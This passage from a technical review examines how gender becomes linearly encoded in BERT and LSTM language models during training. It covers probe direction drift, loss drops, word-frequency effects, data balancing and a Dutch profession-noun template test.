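| aunt | (3, 5) | (−5, 3) | −8 | −2 |
| father | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | −4 | +2 |
| uncle | (5, 3) | (−3, 5) | −8 | +2 |

A new probe separates the words as well as before, so a plot of accuracy would be flat. However, the earlier probe now labels all four words female.

### Measuring the angle

The usual way to compare the directions from checkpoints *s* and *t* is the cosine of the angle between them:

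cos θ = ⟨*w*ₛ, *w*ₜ⟩ / (‖*w*ₛ‖ ‖*w*ₜ‖).

Dividing by the two lengths removes the arbitrary scale that a support vector machine gives to *w*. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example it is 0, so the direction has turned by 90 degrees.

In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, and 95% of random pairs are between 86 and 94 degrees apart. A direction that turns 45 degrees is therefore still closely related to the original, since their cosine of 0.71 is about twenty standard deviations above the average for random pairs.

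A probe for a property with many classes, such as parts of speech, finds several directions at once, which together span a subspace. To compare two subspaces, researchers describe each by a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. The subspace angles are

θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂),

where σᵢ are the singular values, which measure how far the subspaces overlap. Large subspaces overlap somewhat by chance. For two random subspaces of 51 dimensions each, a typical cosine is √(51/768), or 0.26, which corresponds to about 75 degrees rather than 90.

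With only one direction per probe, the subspace angle formula gives a single angle between 0 and 90 degrees and ignores the sign of the cosine. For gender it is better to keep the sign, because if the male side is always positive, a cosine of −0.9 means the direction has almost reversed, but the subspace angle would be only 26 degrees.

### How much of the turning comes from the probe?

The fitted direction *w* depends on the words used to fit it as well as on the model. With only 62 words in 768 dimensions, many boundaries separate the Dutch words almost equally well, so a small shift in the word vectors could change *w* a lot even if the model's encoding of gender had hardly changed.

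Klein and colleagues could measure this effect by randomly dividing their 31 word pairs into two groups and fitting a probe to each group at the same checkpoint. Pairs with related words, such as *vader* and *schoonvader*, would stay in the same group. Any angle between the two probes' directions would come from the choice of words. Averaging the cosine between the directions over many random divisions would give a reliability, *r*, for that checkpoint.

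The same groups can then correct the comparison between checkpoints. If the errors of the two probes are independent, the cosine between the underlying directions is roughly

cos θ ≈ cos(*w*ₛ from group 1, *w*ₜ from group 2) / √(*r*ₛ*r*ₜ).

Suppose the reliability is 0.6 at both checkpoints and the cosine between checkpoints is 0.45. The raw angle is 63 degrees, but the corrected cosine is 0.75, so the model's gender direction has turned by about 41 degrees. The two probes need to be trained on different words because a word's peculiarities tend to persist from one checkpoint to the next, so reusing the same words could make the direction look more stable than it is. The correction fails at the start of training, when accuracy is near chance and *r* is near zero, because there is no general gender direction to compare.

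Comparing distant checkpoints also helps distinguish drift from probe error, because drift usually accumulates while probe error adds about the same amount to every comparison. If a direction turned by 45 degrees nine times, with each turn unrelated to the earlier ones, its final cosine with the starting direction would be 0.71⁹, or about 0.04, which is no better than chance. If probe error alone caused the 45-degree differences, the first and last directions would also be about 45 degrees apart.

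### What researchers have measured for gender

The closest evidence to a measured change in the gender direction is the early switching between candidate gender units in the English recurrent model, which stopped after about 30% of epoch 1. Van der Wal and colleagues describe this phase as the model exploring ways to represent gender, but chance may be a simpler explanation. When no unit carries much information about gender, one of the 650 will still rank highest by chance, and it can stay there for several checkpoints because the embeddings change gradually. In that case, the model had not yet formed a stable gender unit.

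The gender direction may also have kept turning after the identity of the best unit stopped changing. That unit's own accuracy rose until about epoch 4, while a classifier using all the other units got worse. For example, if *w* has length 1 and its component along that unit's axis rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the angle between *w* and the axis would fall from 60 to 26 degrees. *w* would have turned by at least 34 degrees while the best unit stayed the same.

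There is little evidence on probe error for gender. Van der Wal and colleagues' two boundaries correlate strongly, which is reassuring, but the fits are far from independent because eight of the nine word pairs used for one were also used for the other.

*Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) computes a principal gender direction at each layer of a finished BERT model and finds a high cosine similarity between the direction in the input layer and those in the twelve layers above. By contrast, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers 17 concepts in 29 models, reports that concept directions rotate substantially from layer to layer. In one of its averages, the directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers where a concept takes shape have a cosine similarity of 0.34, an angle of about 70 degrees. This figure depends on how finely the method divides the layers, since a shorter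 stretch leaves less room to rotate. Neither result is about training, but because the direction may differ between layers, comparisons between checkpoints should use the same layer each time.

### Nine other properties in BERT

The most detailed measurements of turning during training come from *Subspace Chronicles*. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of nine tasks at each of 290 BERT checkpoints from five seeds. The tasks were parts of speech, syntactic dependencies, semantic tags, named entities, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), topic, sentiment, question answering and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another). None of the tasks is predicting gender, though coreference uses gender when a pronoun has to match a noun.

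Learning was steepest from step 1,000 to step 10,000. By the end of that phase, scores for parts of speech and topic had passed 90% of their final values, while scores for syntactic dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000 to do so. Scores for named entities kept improving after that, mainly for open-ended categories such as people and organisations.

The angles between probes for the same task were as follows.

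| Probes compared | Typical angle |
|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 | about 45° |
| Successive checkpoints near the end of training | 5–20° |
| Same starting weights, slightly different training text | about 60° |
| Different random seeds, same step | over 80° |

The checkpoints in the first row are 1,000 steps apart and those in the second are 100,000 steps apart, so the gender direction's turning per step slowed far more than one would think from the angles alone. But it was still turning late in training. If it turned 10 degrees in each of the 18 intervals from step 200,000 to step 2 million, each time in a new direction, it would end up about 41 degrees from where it started.

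Some of the 45 degrees may come from the probes shifting their weight to higher layers during the same phase, rather than from a change in how any one layer encodes a property. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measure a probe's depth as Σ *i*αᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight on layer *i*, so a probe with its weight split equally between layers 4 and 8 has a depth of 6. By the end of training, syntactic tasks had settled in the middle layers, topic in lower layers, and sentiment and inference in higher ones. These depths varied little between seeds, even though the directions from different seeds were over 80 degrees apart.

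Sampling error should be smaller here than in the Dutch study. The part-of-speech probes, for instance, were trained on 115,812 sentences, while the Dutch gender probe was trained on 62 words. But the same labelled sentences were used at every checkpoint, so the small angles late in training do not show how much a different sample would have changed the probes.

The codelength (the number of bits needed to transmit the labels) also continued to change after scores had levelled off. It kept falling after step 10,000 for parts of speech, and it fell for coreference, question answering and inference even though their scores hardly rose. Something similar could be happening in the Dutch model after epoch 20, when the gender probe's accuracy is almost flat.

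*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to seven tasks in Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. Again, none of the tasks was gender, which the study measured only in the models' outputs. The angle between successive checkpoints rose until step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then fell to about 20 degrees. Part of the early rise may be due to checkpoint spacing, because the gap between checkpoints roughly doubles each time up to step 1,000. The gaps do not shrink after that, so spacing cannot explain the later fall.

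The angles may have fallen partly because of the training schedule. In *PolyPythias*, they roughly followed the learning rate, which peaked around step 2,000 and then declined. A direction could stop turning because each update is smaller, rather than because training has reached a better direction for encoding the property. The link was looser in BERT, where the largest shifts came around step 100, when the learning rate was still far below its peak at step 10,000.

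Gender might follow the same course as these properties, but that is an extrapolation. Lexical gender depends mainly on the word itself, as part of speech often does, which is a reason to expect its direction to settle fairly early. But the Dutch model trained on far less text and went through it 100 times, and without its number of training steps, we can't convert steps 1,000 to 10,000 into epochs for that model.

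### Does the whole space rotate?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) finds that much of the difference between seeds is a rotation of the whole space, so angles above 80 degrees between seeds need not mean that every model represents a property in its own way. McCann compared nine small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. In most layers, a dictionary learned from one model rebuilt another model's vectors less accurately than guessing their average would.

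McCann then computed the single rotation *R* that best aligned the two models' vectors for the same text. After this rotation, the same dictionary explained 85–99% of the variation. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which would put most corresponding directions close to 90 degrees apart. But even after rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was only about 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, so a gender direction rotated from one model into another might fit only roughly.

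McCann also compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single run. The best rotation between them, *R*, was at a distance ‖*R* − *I*‖ of 16.81 from no rotation, about half the 32 for random rotations in 512 dimensions. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is 1 − ‖*R* − *I*‖²/(2 × 512), or 0.72 here, so a typical direction turned by about 44 degrees over nearly the whole run. Undoing the rotation restored much, but not all, of the dictionary's fit.

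If the gender direction rotates only because the whole representation space rotates, its relation to the rest of the model's information stays the same. Researchers could test this by computing the rotation *R* between two Dutch checkpoints from the vectors of ordinary words, applying it to the earlier gender direction, and comparing the result with the later one. Any remaining angle larger than the probe error would mean that the gender direction had changed relative to everything else.

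### Following features without labels

Other researchers track whatever features a model develops instead of choosing a property in advance, so they have to match features across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that matching features between separately trained dictionaries is error-prone, because even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features. A gender probe avoids this problem because its labels are the same at every checkpoint.

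In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) initialize each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one, so that each feature keeps the same index throughout training. They mainly studied a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and measured the cosine between each feature's direction and its final direction. The cosine was low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. Xu and colleagues judged a feature's meaning from the passages that activated it most, and found that many directions continued to drift after the meaning had settled. This is the closest parallel to a gender direction that turns while accuracy stays flat. The end of the curve is less informative because the cosine must reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where each direction is compared with itself.

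A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints and gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and reports that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, with more complex ones emerging later. *Crosscoding Through Time* compares a model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The model performed similarly at the last two checkpoints, which shared many of the most influential features, but many other features mattered at only one of the two. A direction that persists may therefore gain or lose importance, and measuring its angle between checkpoints would not show this.

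### Using a direction from another checkpoint

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues warn that shifts like these can make projecting out a probe's direction less effective at removing bias. If someone removed a gender direction found at an earlier checkpoint, a fraction sin θ of the later direction would remain, where θ is the angle between the two. That fraction is 71% for a 45-degree turn and 17% for a 10-degree turn. Even the smaller remainder could let a new probe separate the words, if little else made the vectors vary along that remaining component.

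## Why does the encoding appear when it does?

The best-supported explanation is that gender helps a model predict hidden words from early in training, and that the model learns the gender of frequent words before that of rare ones. A sudden improvement in the Dutch model's predictions just before gender accuracy levelled off may also have contributed, but the only evidence for this is the timing in one training run. No one seems to have changed any of these possible causes and measured the effect on a gender probe throughout training, so the evidence is either correlational or about related measures.

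### Gender helps to predict hidden words

In the earlier sentence "My aunt has lost her keys", with "her" hidden, a model that has learned which words fit between "lost" and "keys", but nothing about gender, might give "her" and "his" a probability of 0.4 each. Its loss would be −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If the model used "aunt" to shift these probabilities to 0.76 and 0.04, the loss would fall to 0.27, so training favours weights that carry information about gender from "aunt" to the gap.

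The way the model computes probabilities also favours a linear form for this information. In the simplest kind of output layer, a word's score is ⟨*h*, *u*⟩, where *h* is the model's vector at the gap and *u* is the word's output embedding. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, so that

ln(*p*(her) / *p*(his)) = ⟨*h*, *u*(her) − *u*(his)⟩.

For the probabilities 0.76 and 0.04, the natural log of their ratio is 2.9. With "uncle" instead of "aunt", it should be about −2.9. The difference *u*(her) − *u*(his) is the same in every sentence, so the vectors at such gaps fall on opposite sides of a single flat boundary.

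A gender probe, however, uses the vectors of visible words such as "aunt". BERT's training affects these vectors too, because some of the positions chosen for prediction keep their original word. The input doesn't show which positions these are, so the model has to make every visible word predictable from its final-layer vector. Whether "aunt" and "mother" fall on the same side of the probe's boundary then depends largely on whether the output embeddings of gendered words share a direction.

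### Why the difference would be the same for every pair

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives the main theoretical account. It concerns models that predict the next word, but masked models use the same softmax and loss. The theory treats each word as a combination of binary concepts, such as male or female, and royal or not. A text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

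Suppose that in any text that leaves gender open, the odds of a male word against its female partner are the same for every such pair. The formula above then gives *u*(king) − *u*(queen) and *u*(man) − *u*(woman) the same product with the vector of each of these texts. The two differences are therefore parallel, apart from any components orthogonal to all of these text vectors.

This condition holds if gender is independent of all other concepts, which is unrealistic for real text. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove a second result about texts that do fix gender. After "She is the", "king" should be far less probable than "queen", and after "He is the" the reverse. Write Δ for a male word's embedding minus its female partner's, and *h*ₘ and *h*𝒻 for the vectors of texts that call for a male and a female word. The relevant part of the loss is then roughly

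exp(−⟨Δ, *h*ₘ⟩) + exp(⟨Δ, *h*𝒻⟩).

If the text vectors stay fixed, every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of *h*ₘ to Δ and subtracts some multiple of *h*𝒻, for every pair of words. The differences for all pairs therefore become parallel in the limit. They share the direction that gives the widest margin, which is also the direction a support vector machine computes.

For example, let *h*ₘ be (1, −1) and *h*𝒻 be (−1, 1). Suppose "king" minus "queen" starts at (1, 0) and "uncle" minus "aunt" at (0, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. After training adds (2, −2) to each difference, they become (3, −2) and (2, −3), and the angle between them falls to 23 degrees. The odds in favour of the word with the right gender rise from about 2.7 to 1 to about 148 to 1. In this account, gender becomes more linear as the model's predictions become more confident. That fits a gradual rise in probe accuracy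 but does not predict when in training the rise happens.

The proof uses plain gradient descent, a simplified loss and fixed text vectors, whereas in a real model the text vectors change along with the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues' simulations are reassuring on this point, because linear representations emerged even when the concepts depended on one another in randomly generated ways. The team also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in the language model LLaMA-2. Because the argument relies on the loss rather than the architecture, it would explain why an LSTM and a BERT both came to encode gender linearly.

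Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the last layer, although experiments often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The Dutch probe does use the final layer's vectors, but standard BERT transforms them nonlinearly before scoring words, so the theory strictly applies to the transformed vectors rather than the ones the probe uses.

Theories of static word embeddings start instead from counts of which words occur near each other. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) assumes that each attribute of a word, such as gender, affects the surrounding words independently of its other attributes. Regular differences between word pairs then follow from the counts. These differences remain after removing most words from the vocabulary, and even after removing the counts for the pairs that make up an analogy, such as "king" with "man".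 A gender direction therefore need not depend on any particular pair of words.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) has the theory that comes closest to predicting when the encoding appears. It describes concepts as principal components of the training text's statistics, and builds on Saxe and colleagues' analysis of small linear networks, which learn strong patterns in the data before weak ones. Gender should be a fairly strong pattern because it affects pronouns, which are among the most frequent words. But no one seems to have calculated how strong it is in the Dutch books or the English Wikipedia text, so we can only roughly expect gender to be learned early.

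### The sudden fall in the loss

Klein and colleagues report that the Dutch model's validation loss fell rapidly over the first 20 epochs, with a sudden drop between epochs 16 and 20. It then declined slowly to 2.23, which means the model typically gave the right word piece a probability of about 11%. Gender accuracy levelled off at about epoch 20, so a general change in the model might have completed its encoding of gender. The drop cannot have started the encoding, because accuracy had already passed 0.68 by the end of epoch 2.

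Sudden drops like this one also occur in English masked models. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base with three random seeds, and each time the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some of the model's attention heads (the components that mix in information from other positions) abruptly began focusing on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, accuracy rose sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one.

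To test whether the attention pattern caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatically related words | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
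| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising the pattern throughout training prevented the sudden rise in grammatical accuracy, which is good evidence that the rise depended on it. Penalising it only briefly at the start slightly lowered the loss, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern competes with other useful strategies early in training.

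Learning syntax could plausibly improve the encoding of gender. In "My aunt's brother has lost his keys", a model that ignores word order and grammar has no basis for preferring "his" to "her". A model that links "lost" to "brother" would predict the pronoun better, and its errors would give clearer information about the gender of each noun. But Chen and colleagues did not probe for gender. In the similarly trained BERT models of *Subspace Chronicles*, probes for parts of speech were already close to their final scores by step 10,000, so information about words can become easy to extract before such a drop in the loss.

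It is also unclear whether the Dutch drop is the same kind of event, because the number of text windows per step is unknown. If each word was in one window, then with 256 windows per step, as Chen and colleagues used, epochs 16 to 20 would cover roughly steps 2,500 to 3,200. With 32 windows per step, they would cover roughly steps 20,000 to 25,000.

A simpler task shows more clearly what can change during a drop in loss. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a four-layer BERT on 7 × 7 matrices to fill in the numbers that had been hidden, about 30% of the entries. The model could work these out because each matrix had rank 2, meaning that all its rows were combinations of the same two rows. The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000 and then fell suddenly.

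Before the drop, the model copied the visible numbers and predicted values near zero for the hidden ones. Replacing its attention with a uniform average over all positions left its error on the hidden entries at 0.2236. After the drop, the same replacement raised the error from 0.0128 to 0.2183. The model had begun to compute the hidden numbers from the other positions.

The Dutch model must have been doing more than copying before epoch 16. The spelling of *tante* ("aunt") and *moeder* ("mother") doesn't mark them as female, so the model could group them only by learning from the words around them. But a rough use of context might be enough for lexical gender. If *haar* ("her") tends to occur near both words, their vectors can become more alike before the model has learned which noun the pronoun refers to. Referential gender may need the more precise use of context that appears after a drop.

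*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes another change that could affect a probe. In small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks, the vectors at different positions became nearly parallel within the first steps of training, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Before the loss fell, they began to spread out again as the model learned where to attend. Multiplying the attention to the relevant positions by ten from the start of training reduced the peak cosine to about 0.6 and shortened the loss plateau, while weakening that attention prolonged it. Gopalani and Hu also found nearly parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo.

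If the Dutch model's word vectors spread out during training, that could explain part of the rise in gender accuracy. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are 0.32 apart. Separating vectors this close requires a long *w*, which a support vector machine penalises, so it may misclassify words that it would classify correctly if their vectors were arranged the same way but further apart. Klein and colleagues could check this by rescaling the vectors at each checkpoint to the same overall spread before fitting the probe.

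The coincidence at epoch 20 is weak evidence for any of these mechanisms. Many skills improve while a model's loss is falling, and gender accuracy must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 1. If the drop mattered, accuracy should have risen unusually fast between epochs 16 and 20. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 points per epoch from epoch 2 to epoch 20, so a rise of about five points over those four epochs would be ordinary. Klein and colleagues do not give the accuracy at epoch 16, but they describe the early rise as steady.

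Training more Dutch models with different seeds would help only if the drop came at different times across runs, but it came at about the same time in Chen and colleagues' three runs. A better test would be to delay the drop, for example by penalising syntactic attention, and see whether the plateau in gender accuracy comes later too.

### Word frequency and co-occurrence

The English study looked for causes in the training text. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the gender scores of 54 occupations with how often each occupation occurred and how often it occurred near gendered words. For the second comparison they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure that Stańczak credits to Church and Hanks (1990):

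PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

Here *x* is an occupation, *y* is a set of female or male words, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that they occur together, estimated from a sliding window of 35 tokens. PMI is high when the two occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies.

Subtracting an occupation's PMI with female words from its PMI with male words gives a single measure of which way it leans. Written with counts *c*, this difference is

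log [*c*(*x*, male) / *c*(*x*, female)] − log [*c*(male) / *c*(female)].

Suppose an occupation occurs near female words 300 times and near male words 100 times, in a text where male words are three times as common overall. The difference is ln(1/3) − ln 3, or about −2.2, so the occupation leans strongly female. The occupation's own count cancels out, so this measure complements word frequency, although it will be noisy for rare words.

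During the first 30% of epoch 1, word frequency was the only statistic that correlated noticeably with the gender scores. Its influence then declined. The scores' correlation with US labour statistics on the share of men and women in each occupation rose to about 0.40 by the end of the consolidation phase and stayed there. It rose fastest while the difference between the PMI values for male and female words was becoming a better predictor of the scores than the two values separately.

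The model never had access to the labour statistics, so the link must come from patterns in the text. PMI measures some of these patterns. Across the 54 occupations, the difference in PMI correlated with the labour statistics at 0.33, compared with −0.23 for PMI with female words alone and 0.12 for PMI with male words alone. With so few occupations, the 95% interval for the 0.33 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.55, and the intervals for the other two correlations include zero. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the model also uses information that PMI does not measure.

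Frequency might matter because the model learns what is particular to a word mainly from that word's occurrences. "Nurse" occurs 783 times in the English text and "receptionist" 66 times. If the occurrences are evenly spread, the model had processed "nurse" about 235 times and "receptionist" about 20 times by the end of the formation phase. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why "nurse" became female earlier. But "nurse" also has a higher PMI with female words, so the comparison does not separate the effects of frequency and PMI. Deleting all but 66 randomly chosen sentences with "nurse" and training the model again could separate them.

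These correlations concern occupations and may not explain when words such as "mother" and "uncle" become separable. Klein and colleagues could test whether frequency matters for these words by checking whether the probe classifies the common ones correctly at earlier checkpoints than the rare ones.

### How much exposure does a linear representation need?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the effect of frequency on factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation they fitted a linear map, *o* ≈ *W***s** + *b*, from the model's vector for the subject (the country) to its vector for the object (the city). They scored each map by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to a chosen alternative, and called a relation nearly perfectly linear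 if its map scored above 0.9.

This score correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text (0.82) than with the separate frequencies of subjects (0.66) and objects (0.59). On average, relations scored above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which Merullo and colleagues had intermediate checkpoints, the number of co-occurrences needed did not depend on the stage of training.

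This suggests that the amount of exposure matters more than the stage of training, which counts against a general transition as the main cause. But the earliest checkpoint came after 41 billion tokens, more text than either gender model processed in all of its training, so an early transition could have been over by then.

The thresholds do not carry over directly to gender. Merullo and colleagues excluded associations such as the one between "pilot" and men because "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". Many words also share a gender, so evidence from *moeder* can help the model encode the gender of a rare word like *barones* ("baroness"). And a model can learn a relation without representing it linearly in this sense. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map for that relation scored only 44%. Those stars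 and constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average.

Lee and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether co-occurrence causes linear representations or only correlates with them. Testing for causation requires changing the training text.

### Changing the training text

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made such changes to study bias, but did not follow a gender probe through training. They used small models similar to BERT, trained on about 100 million words, including speech to children, books and subtitles. Training one takes about 30 hours of GPU time, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT, so they could repeat it with several versions of the text.

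In the original text, male terms make up 2.07% of the words and female terms 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered term, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy with the genders swapped, so for "She is a nurse" they would add "He is a nurse". This balanced the genders but enlarged the text by about 59%. As a control, they made another version by duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences without changing them. They compared all models over the same 140,000 steps, which is about 20 passes through the original text but 12.6 through either enlarged version.

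Trhlik and colleagues measured bias as the share of test items on which a model prefers a stereotypical sentence or word to an alternative, averaged over two benchmarks. Models trained on the original text acquired bias early, while their grammar and general knowledge improved more gradually. Adding the swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, and four random seeds gave similar curves. Adding the duplicated sentences instead slowed learning by about as much but reduced bias only slightly, so the reduction came mostly from the content of the added sentences and not from the size of the text. Trhlik and colleagues plot the effect without stating its size, and their average includes stereotypes about characteristics other than gender, such as race.

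The balanced text differs from the control in how much it mentions gender as well as in how evenly. Every sentence with a gendered term gained a copy, so such sentences must have made up about 59% of the original text, and they make up about 74% of the balanced text. In the control, their share stays at about 59%. Duplicating these sentences without swapping the gendered terms would isolate the effect of balance.

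Trhlik and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't enlarge the text. They used a language model to rewrite passages to refer to people of a different gender or race, and it changed the gender in 79% of them. The rewriting reduced bias more than the swapped copies did. But it also added mentions of non-binary people and new wording, so balance between male and female may not be the only reason bias fell.

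Fitting gender probes to these models at each checkpoint would help to separate the explanations. Swapping "My aunt has lost her keys" gives "My uncle has lost his keys", in which the noun still predicts the pronoun. If that link drives the encoding, words like "aunt" and "uncle" should become separable about as early as they do without swapping. Occupation scores should move towards zero, because "nurse" would now occur as often near "he" as near "she". If "aunt" and "uncle" became separable later, the delay might have nothing to do with gender, since duplicating sentences also slowed learning. The control models would show how much delay to expect from duplication alone.

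## Can the rest of the sentence change a word's encoded gender?

In the Dutch BERT, changing the subject of a sentence from a man to a woman hardly changes the gender score of a profession noun later in the sentence. Klein and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to use explicit gender cues. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures one direction in one layer, and the probe learned that direction from words whose gender is the same in every sentence. Small transformers trained on artificial French seem to use context almost perfectly, but the probe in that study was trained on different examples.

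### The Dutch template test

The test sentences follow the pattern "[subject] is een [profession]", as in *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber"). The subject is a pronoun or a noun with a clear gender, such as *hij* ("he") or *de tante* ("the aunt"). Klein and colleagues list 46 professions that have both an unmarked noun and a female form with a suffix. They call 27 of these stereotypically female because women made up more than half of the workers in Dutch labour statistics for 2024. They excluded ungrammatical combinations such as *De man is een verpleegster* ("The man is a female nurse"), leaving 5,148 sentences.

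A sentence counts as correct if the sign of the profession noun's score on the gender direction *w* matches the subject's gender. Accuracy was 82.5% when the subject's gender matched the profession's stereotype and 43.7% when it did not.

With female subjects, accuracy depended heavily on the form of the noun. For unmarked nouns, it was 60% in stereotypically female professions and 9% in stereotypically male ones. For nouns with a female suffix, it was 97% and 83%.

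Accuracy is an awkward measure of the subject's effect. Even if the score ignored the subject, a noun that always scored female would be right with every female subject and wrong with every male one. How often each kind of noun scores female is a clearer measure. For male subjects, this share is 100% minus the accuracy.

| Most workers are | Subject | Noun | Accuracy | Share read as female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
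| women | female | unmarked | 60% | 60% |
| women | male | unmarked | 40% | 60% |
| men | female | unmarked | 9% | 9% |
| men | male | unmarked | 93% | 7% |
| women | female | female suffix | 97% | 97% |
| men | female | female suffix | 83% | 83% |

For unmarked nouns, changing the subject makes no difference in professions with mostly female workers and a two-percentage-point difference in the others, while changing the type of profession makes a difference of more than 50 points.

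These shares count only the signs of the scores, so the subject could move every score without pushing many across zero, but only if the shift were small. If the scores within each group of professions form a bell curve, moving them all by a tenth of a standard deviation would change a share of 60% by about four points, or one profession in 27. The two-point difference in male-dominated professions corresponds to about 0.14 standard deviations, while the two groups of professions are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. The shares could still hide a larger effect if a female subject moved some nouns towards female and others towards male.

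The recomputed shares weaken two of the paper's more specific claims. Klein and colleagues report that going against the stereotype lowers accuracy by 53 points for male subjects and 32 for female ones, and infer that such sentences disrupt the model more when the subject is male. But the female figure averages unmarked nouns with suffixed ones, which male subjects never have. For unmarked nouns alone, accuracy with female subjects falls from 60% to 9%. That is a drop of 51 points, almost the same as for male subjects.

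The default gender of an unmarked noun depends on the profession. In male-dominated professions most unmarked nouns score male, and in female-dominated ones most score female, even when the subject is a man. Their claim that generic forms systematically default to male therefore holds only for male-dominated professions. There is still some tilt towards male, since 40% of the unmarked nouns in female-dominated professions score male, while only about 8% of those in male-dominated professions score female.

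### How Dutch uses unmarked nouns

Part of this tilt may come from how Dutch writers refer to women. Dutch has several female suffixes, including *-ster* in *kapster* ("hairdresser"), *-e* in *docente* ("teacher"), *-es* in *kunstenares* ("artist") and *-in* in *kokkin* ("cook"). A *lerares* is always a female teacher, but a *leraar* can be a teacher of any gender. Some female forms, such as *directrice* ("director") and *secretaresse* ("secretary"), can sound diminutive or pejorative. Speakers also tend to avoid female forms for prestigious professions such as *advocaat* ("lawyer").

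When writers do use a female form, a larger share of the unmarked noun's uses refer to men. Suppose some books mention 100 nurses, of whom 87 are women, as in the labour statistics, and call 70 of these women *verpleegster*. The unmarked *verpleger* then occurs 30 times, for 17 women and 13 men, so it refers to a woman only 57% of the time. A model that learned this usage correctly would give *verpleger* only a weak female lean.

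The labour statistics are therefore a poor guide to what a model should learn about unmarked nouns. They also describe 2024, more than a decade after linguists compiled the corpus. A better baseline would be how often each unmarked noun refers to a woman in the 508 books. Researchers could also test nouns such as *leerkracht* ("teacher"), which is neutral in form and has no historical link to men. If *leerkracht* scored less male than *leraar*, the male tilt would probably come from the unmarked forms.

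The suffix results show that *w* can detect gender in profession nouns when the noun itself is marked for gender. Only four of the 46 female forms end in *-es* or *-in*, the two suffixes in the probe's word list, so familiar endings alone cannot explain the results. Klein and colleagues say that suffixed nouns score female regardless of the pronoun, but they tested these nouns only with female subjects. The claim is plausible because the subject has little effect on unmarked nouns, but testing it would require ungrammatical sentences like *De man is een verpleegster*.

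Even the effect of the suffix has more than one possible explanation. *Verpleegster* has a female ending, but it has also occurred near other female words throughout training. Klein and colleagues suggest separating these influences with invented professions such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, which have no stereotypes attached.

### The missing intercept

The formula printed for the template test leaves out the probe's intercept *b*, so it can misclassify nouns close to the boundary. If *b* were −0.5, the formula would classify a noun with a score of +0.3 as male, but the probe would classify it as female. A positive *b* would cause the opposite error.

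Klein and colleagues do not report *b*, and their code may include it even though the formula does not. *b* is unlikely to be very large compared with the spread of the scores, because then nearly all nouns would score on the same side of zero. Instead, most suffixed nouns score female and most unmarked nouns for male-dominated professions score male. But a moderate *b* could create the tilt towards male, or make it look weaker than it is.

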